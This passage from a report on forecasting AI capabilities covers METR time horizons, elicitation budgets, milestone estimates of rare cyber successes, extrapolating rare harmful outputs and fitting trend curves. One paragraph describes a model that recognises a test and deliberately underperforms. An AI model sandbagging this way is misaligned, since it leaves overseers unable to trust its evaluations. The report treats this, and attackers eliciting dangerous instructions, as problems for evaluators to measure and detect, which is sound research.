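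Horizons at higher reliability need still more data. The January note estimates that a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. Simple arithmetic gives a similar number, since a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tasks in a row. A much smaller test could easily miss its failures. Nearly all the tasks would also have to work properly. If 2% were broken, even a perfect model would score 98%, and METR would have to put its 99% horizon at zero.

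The 80% horizon needs fewer tasks, but it isn't an independent measurement. METR fits one curve with two parameters to all of a model's results, so better results on hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon by making the curve shallower.

A time horizon measured on software tasks does not transfer to other fields. Horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks, partly because models were poor at interpreting what was on the screen.

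### How modelling choices change the estimate

In March 2026, METR removed a penalty term that had mistakenly made every fitted curve slightly too shallow. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. METR then examined how other reasonable choices would change the results. Claude Opus 4.6's result was the most sensitive to these choices because its horizon, about 12 hours, was closest to the length of the longest tasks in the suite.

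| Change to the analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| METR's corrected calculation | 11 h 59 min |
| Count every task under 15 minutes as a success | about 9 h |
| Adjust for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Use private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Use private tasks only and adjust for errors in task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Better results on short tasks can reduce the 50% horizon. The standard curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks, so a steep curve fits poorly when there are a few careless failures on them. The best fit is then a shallower curve, which also predicts more success on very long tasks. Removing the short-task failures makes the curve steeper, which lowers the 50% horizon by a quarter but nearly doubles the 80% horizon to more than two hours.

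Leaving out the public tasks had a large effect on Opus 4.6's 50% horizon, mostly because of a handful of AI research tasks on which the model did especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. For most other models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by no more than 10%.

Errors in the human times are harder to correct. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts take between a third and three times a task's true length. When researchers had to estimate the length without a successful human attempt, 80% of their estimates were within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore likely to include many whose lengths METR overestimated, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task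 lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. This reduced Opus 4.6's horizon by 36%, equivalent to about 12 weeks of progress at a doubling time of 131 days. METR considers the size of this correction very uncertain and could not rule out any reduction from 0% to 60%.

Most of the alternatives lower the newest models' horizons more than those of older models, and so would also make recent progress look slower. Their estimates generally stay inside the published intervals, and METR still considers the selection of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. METR also compared curves by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. A simpler curve, with the same steepness for every AI model, predicted these results most accurately, because estimating a separate steepness for each model added more noise than information.

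### Systematic errors

An agent that runs out of tokens counts as having failed, even if it was making progress. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, the tokens needed for a task rise roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take, from thousands for a one-minute task to millions for an hour-long one. A fixed budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. Agents solved about 8% of the institute's narrow cyber tasks only when given budgets of 10 million tokens or more.

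For the best models, raising the token budget from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the 80% horizon on these tasks from about 2 hours to 14. Newer models also gained more from the extra tokens than older ones. Among models released in the past year, the fitted trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A low, fixed budget can therefore make both current ability and its growth look smaller than they are. AISI recommends reporting how the score changes with the budget, and treating the score as a lower bound if it is still rising when the test ends. Extra tokens don't help on every test; on HealthBench, which tests medical conversations, every model's score reached a plateau within its usual budget.

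Other weaknesses in elicitation have a similar effect. METR (2024) proposed that evaluators start with basic elicitation, then examine the remaining failures and treat the ones that moderate effort would probably fix differently from the rest. Without doing all the work themselves, evaluators can then estimate what a determined user could achieve, but the estimate depends on human judgement about which failures are easy to fix.

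Evaluators also need to know which model they tested. A developer may give them an early checkpoint (a version saved during training) and then train the model further before release. A forecaster who attributes the checkpoint's result to the released model adds an error of unknown size. If evaluators record the exact version, date and agent software, others can at least identify such a mismatch.

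A model that suspects it is being tested may behave differently than it would in use. If it deliberately does badly, more runs will give a more precise estimate of its lowered performance, but won't show what it can do. A model can also recognise a test and still try its best, so its suspicion alone doesn't prove that the score is too low. Evaluators can look for unexplained failures on tasks that the model has solved in other settings, which could be signs of deliberate underperformance.

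Saturation also limits what a result can show. METR's suite in March 2026 had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so success on nearly all of it would show that a model's time horizon was long but would set almost no upper limit on it. Forecasters should treat such a result as a lower bound. If they read it as an exact value, progress would seem to level off only because the suite had no longer tasks.

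### Estimating success rates near zero

For some dangerous tasks, even a success rate of one in a thousand matters, because an attacker can try many times. Complete runs give little information about rates this low. Ten failures in ten attempts are compatible with a success rate as high as 31%. To rule out a rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 3,000 runs without a success.

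The milestone method, which Phuong and colleagues introduced in 2024, divides a task into stages that the agent must complete in order. The evaluator starts the agent at the beginning of each stage, as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplies the success rates:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₖ | Mₖ₋₁)

If a task has four stages and the agent has a 20% chance of passing each, its overall success rate is 0.16%. An evaluator would need 625 complete runs on average to see one success, but only about five attempts at each stage to see the agent pass it.

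*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale et al., 2024) compared these estimates with actual success rates on ten tasks, using 100 complete runs of each task and 100 attempts at each stage. When a complete run counted as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the actual rate fell outside the method's 97.5% interval on just one task. When any run that reached the right final answer counted, the actual rate fell outside the interval on seven tasks, and the milestone estimates were consistently too low. Agents had found routes that skipped or reordered the expected stages. The tasks were chosen to be highly sequential, which favours the method, so the bias could be larger in realistic cyber operations with many possible routes.

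Højmark and colleagues also tested a method in which an expert chooses among several actions that the model proposes at each step. The method ranks the actions by the probability the model assigns them, and multiplies the estimated success rate by 1/(i(i + 1)) when the expert chooses the action ranked i. Choosing even the top action halves the estimate, so a model that needed no help on a ten-step task would get an estimated success rate below 0.1%. In the experiments, the estimates were far too low and had little relation to the actual rates.

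Even if an agent fails every attempt at every milestone in an evaluation, the risk in real use still depends on whether it keeps its progress after a failure. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) reanalysed a result from Phuong and colleagues in which two early Gemini models failed all ten attempts at each of four milestones. They asked how many attempts an agent could make before its probability of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The answer was at least 169 attempts at individual milestones if each failure sends the agent back to the start, but only ten if the agent keeps its progress.

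The smaller number is more relevant because an intruder who has gained access to one machine often keeps that access after a later step fails. Both calculations also make two assumptions that can't be tested with the record of failures. They assume that the agent can't skip a milestone, and that it does no better in real use than from the starting points the evaluators prepared.

### From a few queries to many

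A different problem arises when a model almost always refuses a dangerous request, but millions of people can make it. A behaviour that never appears in 1,000 test queries may appear regularly among a billion. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that even OpenAI's simulations of deployment, which estimate how common a behaviour will be, become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough.

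Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information from each query by measuring its elicitation probability p, the probability that the model's answer will show the behaviour. A query that produces a refusal may still have a one-in-a-million probability of producing harmful instructions. The method extrapolates from the test queries with the highest probabilities. It converts each p into a score:

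ψ = −ln(−ln p)

If S is the share of queries that score above ψ, extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores approximately follow a straight line:

ln S = aψ + b

Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest-scoring test queries. To forecast the riskiest of n queries, they set S to 1/n, solve for ψ and convert it back into a probability.

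On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least one in 10,000. Between the two, −ln p falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 again gives a predicted probability of 0.2% for the riskiest of 10,000 queries, and dividing a third time gives 1.7% for the riskiest of 100,000.

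Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to predict the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to predict the highest among 90,000. The method's forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

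Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

The largest extrapolations covered three orders of magnitude, while the gap between a test of 1,000 queries and billions in real use is at least six. The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, but attackers change their approach when a request fails.

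A later test shows how much the choice of queries matters. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real user prompts marked as toxic and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low, although there were only about eight times as many deployment prompts as test prompts. They explain that this can happen when the real queries include a rare, especially risky kind missing from the test, or when the highest scores rise faster than a straight line. They propose training models so that the highest risk scores follow the line more closely, which reduced the errors in their experiments.

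The extrapolation applies to one fixed model that receives more queries. Forecasting a future model's failures would also require predicting how the whole distribution of elicitation probabilities changes from one model to the next.

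## Choosing between a straight trend and a more complex curve

A forecaster with scores for only a handful of models has to choose which trend to fit, and the choice can move a predicted date by years. The time horizon is the most debated example, because METR's results go back to GPT-2 and anyone can download them. Forecasters usually plot the logarithm of the horizon, so exponential growth appears as a straight line and a change in the doubling time appears as a bend.

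### The candidate shapes

In these formulas, y is the natural logarithm of the horizon, t is the release date, and the other letters are constants that the forecaster estimates from the data.

| Shape | Formula | Constants | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | 2 | stays the same |
| Line with a break | y = a + bt, with slope b + c after date s | 4 | changes once |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | 3 | keeps shrinking if c is positive |
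| Power law | y = a + b(t + s)^p | 4 | keeps shrinking if p is above 1 |
| S-curve | y = ln γ − ln(1 + e^(−δ(t − s))) | 3 | keeps growing as the horizon nears its ceiling, γ |

The main argument for a straight line is that the causes of progress have grown exponentially. Developers have multiplied their training compute by a roughly constant factor each year. If they continue, and if each doubling of the horizon needs the same proportional increase in compute and research effort, the line should stay straight.

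A new training method could produce a break in the trend. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that several related changes came within a few months of each other, including heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and more compute used to generate answers.

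People who expect growth faster than exponential often argue that AI will speed up AI research, so each improvement brings the next one sooner. Another argument is that people can work on projects of almost any length, so an AI that matched them at everything would have no finite horizon. If such an AI arrives at some definite date, the curve must bend upwards before then. A two-year project may also need few skills that a one-year project doesn't, so later doublings of the horizon could be easier.

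An S-curve makes sense if progress depends on something that runs out, such as money, electricity or the gains available from one method. But a limited resource doesn't always imply a ceiling. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent pace to developers' rapid increase in spending on reinforcement learning, and predicts a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, once that spending makes up a sizable share of all compute. The slowdown would appear as a second break in the trend on a log plot.

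### What an extra parameter costs

A quadratic always fits past data at least as well as a line, because it becomes a line when c is zero. The Akaike information criterion, a standard way to compare statistical models, therefore adds a penalty for each quantity that the forecaster estimates. The version corrected for small samples is:

AICc = n ln(RSS/n) + 2k + 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1)

Here n is the number of AI models, RSS is the sum of the squared distances between the points and the curve, and k is the number of estimated quantities, including the noise variance. So k is 3 for a line and 4 for a quadratic. The shape with the lower AICc is preferable.

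With 6 models, the penalty terms add up to 18 for the line and 48 for the quadratic. The quadratic scores better only if 6 times the logarithm of the ratio of squared errors exceeds 30, so it must cut the squared error by a factor of e^5, or about 148. With 12 models, the penalties are 9.0 and 13.7, and cutting the squared error by a factor of about 1.5 is enough. A line with a break has four constants, so k is 5. With 12 models, it must cut the straight line's squared error by a factor of 2.5. With 6 models, n − k − 1 is zero, so the criterion is undefined for it.

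The correction matters most for small samples. Without it, a quadratic fitted to results from 6 models would be chosen over a line if it reduced the squared error by a factor of 1.4. If the true trend were straight, noise alone would produce a reduction that large more than a third of the time.

Knowledge from outside the data can reduce the penalty for a more complex shape. If a forecaster uses the release of the first reasoning model to fix the date of the break in advance, the bent line has only three constants left to estimate and gets the same penalty as a quadratic. If the forecaster searches the data for the best-fitting date, the penalty should cover all four constants and be a little larger still, because trying many dates gives more chances to fit noise.

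These calculations assume that each model's error is independent of the others'. In METR's data, all the models attempt many of the same tasks, so one task with an inaccurate time estimate can shift several models' points together. Twelve models then provide less information than twelve with independent errors would.

Extra parameters are easier to justify when data are plentiful. METR fitted a separate flexible curve to each model's successes and failures, but these curves predicted unseen results no better than the simple logistic curve. Fithian and a co-author fitted one flexible curve shared by all 26 AI systems, using results from 228 tasks, which improved the predictions. A trend over release dates has far fewer data points, because each model contributes only one and usually only models that set a new record are included.

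### How fast the error grows

Even if the trend really is straight, uncertainty about its slope matters more the further the forecast extends. Farmer and Lafond (2016), in *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, studied this with historical data on 53 technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a constant amount, the drift, plus a random amount with standard deviation K, and later years don't cancel out earlier surprises. If a forecaster estimates the drift from the last m yearly changes and predicts τ years ahead, the variance of the error is:

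K²(τ + τ²/m)

The first term comes from the τ random changes still to happen. The second comes from error in the estimated drift, which the forecast repeats every year. With m = 5, the variance is 1.2K² one year ahead and 7.2K² four years ahead, so the typical error grows from 1.1K to 2.7K. Beyond five years, error in the drift contributes more variance than the future random changes do.

Suppose K, the typical deviation of the horizon's yearly growth from its average, is half a doubling. The standard error four years ahead is then 1.3 doublings, and a 95% interval extends by a factor of about six in each direction. The real interval should be wider, because the forecaster must also estimate K from the same five changes. Farmer and Lafond found that unusually large changes tended to follow one another, which increases the error further. This uncertainty remains even if the forecaster has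 chosen the right shape for the trend.

### Why early data don't fix a ceiling

The S-curve in the table corresponds to this formula for the horizon h:

h = γ/(1 + e^(−δ(t − s)))

Well before the midpoint s, where the horizon is half the ceiling γ, a logistic curve is almost the same as exponential growth. When the horizon has reached 10% of its ceiling, it is 10% below the pure exponential, and at 20% it is 20% below. The confidence interval for a single model's horizon often extends by a factor of two in each direction, so a forecaster couldn't detect a gap this small.

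Many different S-curves also look nearly the same early on. For example, doubling a curve's ceiling and moving its midpoint one doubling time later barely changes its early section. Early data can therefore determine the growth rate but not the ceiling, which could be anywhere above the current level.

Epidemiologists faced the same problem in 2020. In *The Turning Point and End of an Expanding Epidemic Cannot Be Precisely Forecast*, Castro and colleagues took an epidemic model that included lockdowns and fitted it to Covid-19 data from Spain. Even after new infections began to slow, they couldn't predict when infections would peak or tell whether the lockdown was strict enough to stop the spread. Their predictions were reliable only a short time ahead, after which the possible paths diverged very quickly. The problem persisted with error-free simulated data, so more accurate case counts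 would not have solved it.

METR gives a similar reason for not fitting an S-curve to time horizons. Growth had shown no sign of slowing, and with data from only the left side of the curve, small differences can lead to "wildly different asymptotes". This is a good reason not to publish an estimate of the ceiling, but it isn't evidence against one.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

In early 2026, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* compared four trend shapes on METR's revised results, which then ended with GPT-5.2. It used a Bayesian model that estimates the difficulty of each task, the ability of each AI model and the trend in ability together. Bayesian methods start from a prior, a set of probabilities chosen before seeing the data, and then update it. The four versions of the model differed only in the trend in ability, which was linear, quadratic, a power law or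 an S-curve with a ceiling. The linear version corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

All four fitted about equally well, both in the accuracy of their probabilities and in predicting results left out of the fit, but their forecasts were very different. The table shows their forecast dates for a 50% horizon of one month and for one of 125 years, a length that forecasters at the AI Futures Project have associated with AI that can automate coding.

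| Trend in ability | One month: mean date | 125 years: mean date | 125 years: 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 | July 2032 | June 2031 to October 2033 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 | December 2028 to January 2033 |
| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 | July 2028 to March 2032 |

The linear and quadratic trends give dates 10 months apart for a one-month horizon and 31 months apart for a 125-year horizon. The S-curve levelled off so early that it almost never reached either horizon. The quadratic's mean date for 125 years falls a year and a half before the start of the linear trend's 95% interval. That interval assumes that the trend is linear, so quoting it alone leaves out the largest source of uncertainty, which is the choice of curve.

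A METR researcher replied that the data go back to 2019 and that most of these shapes would probably fit the earlier years badly. The researcher guessed that a line and a power law slightly steeper than a line would fit the whole period best. The author then repeated the analysis with all the available models and again found little difference in fit. But the longer record had a visible bend that no single smooth curve followed well.

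The two sides also disagreed about 80% horizons. Tasks that take people the same time can differ greatly in difficulty for AI, and the author argued that METR had ignored this and overstated 80% horizons about tenfold. The METR researcher answered that METR fits its curve to all the tasks of each length, easy and hard, so the curve already reflects the variation. The author accepted that the original description of METR's method was wrong. A statistician who works with METR had built another Bayesian version, which gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that the difference came from tasks whose human times were only estimates.

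This dispute affects the level of the trend more than its shape. The model forecasts when the 80% horizon will reach 125 years. Allowing for the variation in difficulty delays that date by 20 months on the linear trend and by 10 months on the quadratic. Switching from the linear trend to the quadratic brings it forward by roughly three years or more.

### Evidence for a break in 2024

The author wanted to try a line with a break, but computing it would have taken too long. A data science student later fitted one and found a break in early 2024, after which ability rose more than seven times as fast. When the student combined the broken and straight lines to get the best predictions, the broken line received 64% of the weight. This is only a slight preference, because the two lines fitted almost equally well.

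In April 2026, Epoch AI ran a harder test of eight trend shapes that was closer to real forecasting. It fitted each shape to early data, predicted the later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. It did this for four measures of ability and chose in advance to judge the shapes mainly by their prediction errors over the following six months.

Progress had sped up on three of the measures (the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks). The best predictions overall came from two lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several smooth curves that grow faster than exponentially did nearly as well, and Epoch concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate.

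The fourth measure, based on unusual machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, and a single line predicted it best. Models get only five attempts per task and no outside tools, which may explain why recent training has helped less. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a break. The three measures that accelerated mostly test programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically and reinforcement learning is easiest to apply. A forecaster can't assume that other abilities, such as helping a novice in a laboratory, accelerated when coding did.

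Part of the bend in METR's data may come from the scale. Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI, so a model's horizon can cross that range with little improvement in ability. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes in 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour in February 2025, so frontier models crossed most of the range at about the time of the supposed break. The scale's effect in this range can't explain the growth since then, from about two hours for o3 in April 2025 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

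Forecasters can also build in a break unintentionally when they choose a starting date. METR's January 2026 revision gave a doubling time of 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. At these rates, starting from the revised estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the horizon would reach a working month (167 hours) in July 2028, September 2027 or February 2027, respectively. All three forecasts are straight lines, but they differ in which older models they treat as part of the trend.

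A trend fitted to a short period shows the recent rate of progress but is noisier. The doubling time of 89 days for the years since 2024 was 109 days on METR's older set of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to that point, compared with 210 historically. A forecaster who used only one year's models would have reached very different conclusions depending on the year.

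### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued that the data supported a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They used METR's horizons for 15 models that had been the best of their time, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. When they fitted a single S-curve, its midpoint, after which growth slows, fell on 6 June 2025.

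An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint. The best models around the fitted midpoint date had horizons of roughly one and a half to two hours, so the fitted ceiling must have been about three to four hours. METR had already published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025, but the paper did not include it. Within two weeks of the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours. Even the bottom of its 95% interval, a little over five hours, was above the likely ceiling.

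The choice of scale helps explain the error. Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in the horizon itself, whereas METR fits a line to its logarithm. A 20% error is 1 minute on a 5-minute horizon and about 35 minutes on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173-minute horizon. Once squared, the error on the longer horizon counts about 1,200 times as much, so a few models from 2025 determined most of the curve. The S-curve's mean squared error was 27 and the exponential's was 340, but the exponential had been fitted to minimise a different kind of error.

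Their more elaborate model multiplied two S-curves, one for base-model ability and one for the extra ability from reasoning. It put the midpoints at November 2024 for base models and June 2026 for reasoning. Its forecast stayed close to METR's long-run exponential until about July 2026, then levelled off. It is plausible that each new technique improves quickly and then runs out of easy gains, and that overall progress looks exponential only while new techniques keep arriving.

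In a simplified version of this model, several S-curves with evenly spaced midpoints multiply together. Ge and colleagues proved that the product grows exponentially at first, then at a gradually falling rate as each S-curve levels off. On a log plot it would curve downwards, whereas METR's data have curved upwards since 2024.

Ge and colleagues acknowledged most of these weaknesses. They called the comparisons unfair because they had evaluated every curve on the data used to fit it, some of their models had more parameters than METR's, and the curves minimised different errors. They said they aimed to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, not to make a rigorous forecast, and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They also called for using later data to judge which model had forecast better.

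Later data have not shown a plateau. In November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published an updated time-horizon chart for METR. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, put the doubling time at about 110 days and reported that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around ten times the ceiling of the single S-curve. METR's long-run exponential was also too low. Extended from o3's horizon with a doubling time of 207 days, it gives about 8 hours in July 2026, but Opus 4.6 had probably passed that length in February.

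The new chart includes much longer tasks than METR's earlier suite, so the forecasts and the later results are not based on exactly the same measure. The trend still seems fairly robust to how METR times those tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertain human times and failed human attempts, and no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Individual horizons were much less stable, rising by 28% to 47% when failed attempts were counted. The trend could still be biased if METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short. Testing this requires data that METR has not released.

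The update also tested work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff found useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results show that models are less capable at such work, but measuring the trend would require results from several generations of models.

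Naam (2026) makes a broader objection in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He compared horizons estimated from the general capability index with OpenAI's and Google's data on how AI performs in their own work. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the METR trend implied. Four months is too short to establish a growth rate, and the benchmark horizons in this comparison were estimates. But the gap in level is large enough that METR's trend needs adjusting before anyone applies it to everyday research work.

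### When the forecast depends on one uncertain number

Forecasts of faster-than-exponential growth often depend on a single growth parameter. The AI Futures Project used one in the forecasts behind its scenario *AI 2027*, published in 2025. In the faster-than-exponential case, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. The project's later model relates the horizon to research progress instead of calendar time, but still has a parameter for how much easier or harder each successive doubling becomes.

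If the next doubling takes T months and each later one takes r times as long as the one before it, the time needed for n doublings is:

T(1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

Suppose the horizon is now 40 hours, the next doubling takes 3.6 months, and each later doubling takes r times as long as the one before. A horizon of 125 working years is about 12.6 doublings away. If r is 1, growth is exponential and the horizon reaches that length in 45 months. It takes 34 months if r is 0.95 and 26 months if r is 0.9. If doublings get slightly slower, with r at 1.05, it takes 61 months. With r at 0.9, even an unlimited number of doublings takes only 36 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point.

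It is hard to tell from past data which of these values is right. Five doublings take 18 months at a constant 3.6 months each (r = 1), and 14.7 months if the first takes 3.6 months and r is 0.9. That difference is less than one doubling, and an error of one doubling is common when measuring a single model's horizon. Yet the dates these two values of r predict for a 125-year horizon are more than a year and a half apart.

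The same difficulty arose in the Bayesian reanalysis when its author tried a curve that becomes infinite at a finite date. The estimate of that date hardly moved from the prior, so the data had added almost nothing. In the power-law version, the data did count against growth slower than exponential. The data therefore provide some evidence about which way the trend bends, but very little about its path after that.

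A forecaster can still justify a value of r with other evidence. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (November 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. They all now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. This evidence is also imprecise, since METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. But it bears directly on whether AI is shortening the time between improvements, which forecasters can't determine from a dozen time horizons.

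### Choosing in practice

With six results or fewer, a straight line on a suitable scale is the sensible place to start because it needs the fewest assumptions and others can easily check it. The forecaster should choose the starting date and the scale before looking at the fit, and show how the forecast changes with other reasonable choices.

If other shapes fit about as well as a line, the forecast should not rely on the line alone. One remedy is to give each shape a weight and average the probabilities that the horizon will pass a threshold by a certain date. This is better than averaging the dates themselves, because an S-curve may never reach the threshold. For example, the linear trend in the reanalysis gives less than a 2.5% chance of a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030. Suppose the quadratic gives 85% and the S-curve gives 0%. With weights of 50% on the line, 30% on the quadratic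 and 20% on the S-curve, the combined probability is about 26%. Swapping the weights on the line and the quadratic raises it to about 43%.

When the data barely favour one shape over another, the weights on each shape mostly reflect the forecaster's prior. If forecasters publish their weights, a reader who thinks an S-curve is more likely can recalculate the result. Readers can also see whether two forecasters disagree about the evidence or only about what they assumed before seeing it.

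Too strong a preference for simplicity can also make forecasts too low. METR's original report of March 2025 noted that the doubling time might have fallen to between three and five months in 2024, but only six data points supported this, as *METR time horizons now 10x year* points out. A forecaster using the corrected Akaike criterion would almost certainly have kept the straight line. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in February 2025. The straight line's seven-month doubling time would have predicted about three hours a year later, and a four-month doubling time about eight, but Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours.

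*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that fell between a straight trend and a more complex curve. In January 2026, the long-run trend suggested a best horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. By early March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were "much too conservative". She had allowed for faster growth but given it too little weight.

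Farmer and Lafond's formula can help show when a forecaster should discard older data. Suppose there are 20 yearly changes, and average yearly growth rose by Δ before the last five. If K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes around their average, a forecast four years ahead has an error variance of 7.2K² using only the last five changes, compared with 4.8K² using all 20. But the average of all 20 is too low by three quarters of Δ, which makes the four-year forecast too low by 3Δ and adds 9Δ² to its expected squared error. The shorter record is therefore better whenever Δ is more than about half of K. Five noisy results are rarely enough to show that a break that small has happened, so the forecaster has to rely on outside evidence, such as a new training method that several developers have adopted, and on which forecast the next few models fit better.

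## Scoring forecasts against later results

We can use new results to choose between rival forecasts only if the forecasters recorded specific predictions beforehand. A prediction that models will soon be good at hacking is compatible with almost any test score. A testable forecast needs to specify the test, the level of elicitation, the date, probabilities for the whole range of results, and a rule for deciding what the result was.

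### What a forecast has to specify

At the end of 2024, AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran a survey in which 421 people forecast AI progress during 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes the survey's rules. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems from real Python projects, only a model's first attempt counted. This rule excluded the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for o3, because that score took the best of five attempts. For Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional competitions, the survey used the task list from August 2024, so later changes to the benchmark couldn't change the question.

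The elicitation level matters just as much. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* compares the same models in two sets of agent software, one of which offers only a command line. The richer software raised GPT-5.4's score by about 4 percentage points and GPT-5's by 25.

Even careful scoring rules don't cover every case. The survey question covered all seven tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research, but the best result at the end of 2025 covered only five. A major update in July 2025 changed most of the tasks in OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* first gave the year-end OSWorld result as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%.

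### How later knowledge leaks into a backtest

A backtest fits a method to older data and scores it on later data that already exist. This takes an afternoon, while a dated forecast, published before anyone knows the result, can take a year to score. Researchers therefore rely heavily on backtests, but when they run one, they already know roughly what happened in the test period.

Knowledge of later results can influence a retrospective forecast through the choice of method. Someone who knows that progress sped up in 2024 will think of testing a trend line whose slope changes, which few people would have tried in 2023. This knowledge can also enter through the data. Benchmarks with long records tend to be those on which models improved steadily, since people lose interest in tests that every model fails or every model passes. An Elo rating calculated today for a 2023 model may also reflect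 comparisons with models that didn't exist then.

Choosing the method with the lowest error adds a further bias. If a researcher tests six methods and picks the best, some of its success is luck, and its next error will probably be larger.

The same difficulty affects research on forecasts made by AI models. *AI forecasting in 2026* casts doubt on papers that use questions whose answers were already known to claim that AI has matched superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction). Many of these papers acknowledge that information about the answers leaked into their tests.

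### Six routes from past data to a score

Pimpale and colleagues first used a backtest to compare six ways of predicting a benchmark score, then published dated forecasts. Each method started with either training compute or release date and predicted the score directly, through the Chatbot Arena Elo rating, or through PC-1, the first principal component of a model's benchmark results.

The backtest used 38 models with Elo ratings and results on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics, knowledge and instruction-following. The models were sorted by release date into four groups of about equal size. Each method was fitted to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and finally to the first three to predict the fourth. This expanding-window procedure imitates a forecaster who learns more as time passes.

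They first tested how well each measure predicted scores when they already knew its value for each model. To limit leakage, they calculated PC-1 only from data available at that point and left out the benchmark they were predicting. The typical error was 6.8 percentage points for PC-1, 8.0 for Elo, 10.2 for compute and 14.6 for release date.

Next they tested the complete routes on frontier models alone. The table gives the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) in percentage points. Squaring the errors makes large misses count heavily.

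| Intermediate measure | Starting from compute | Starting from release date |
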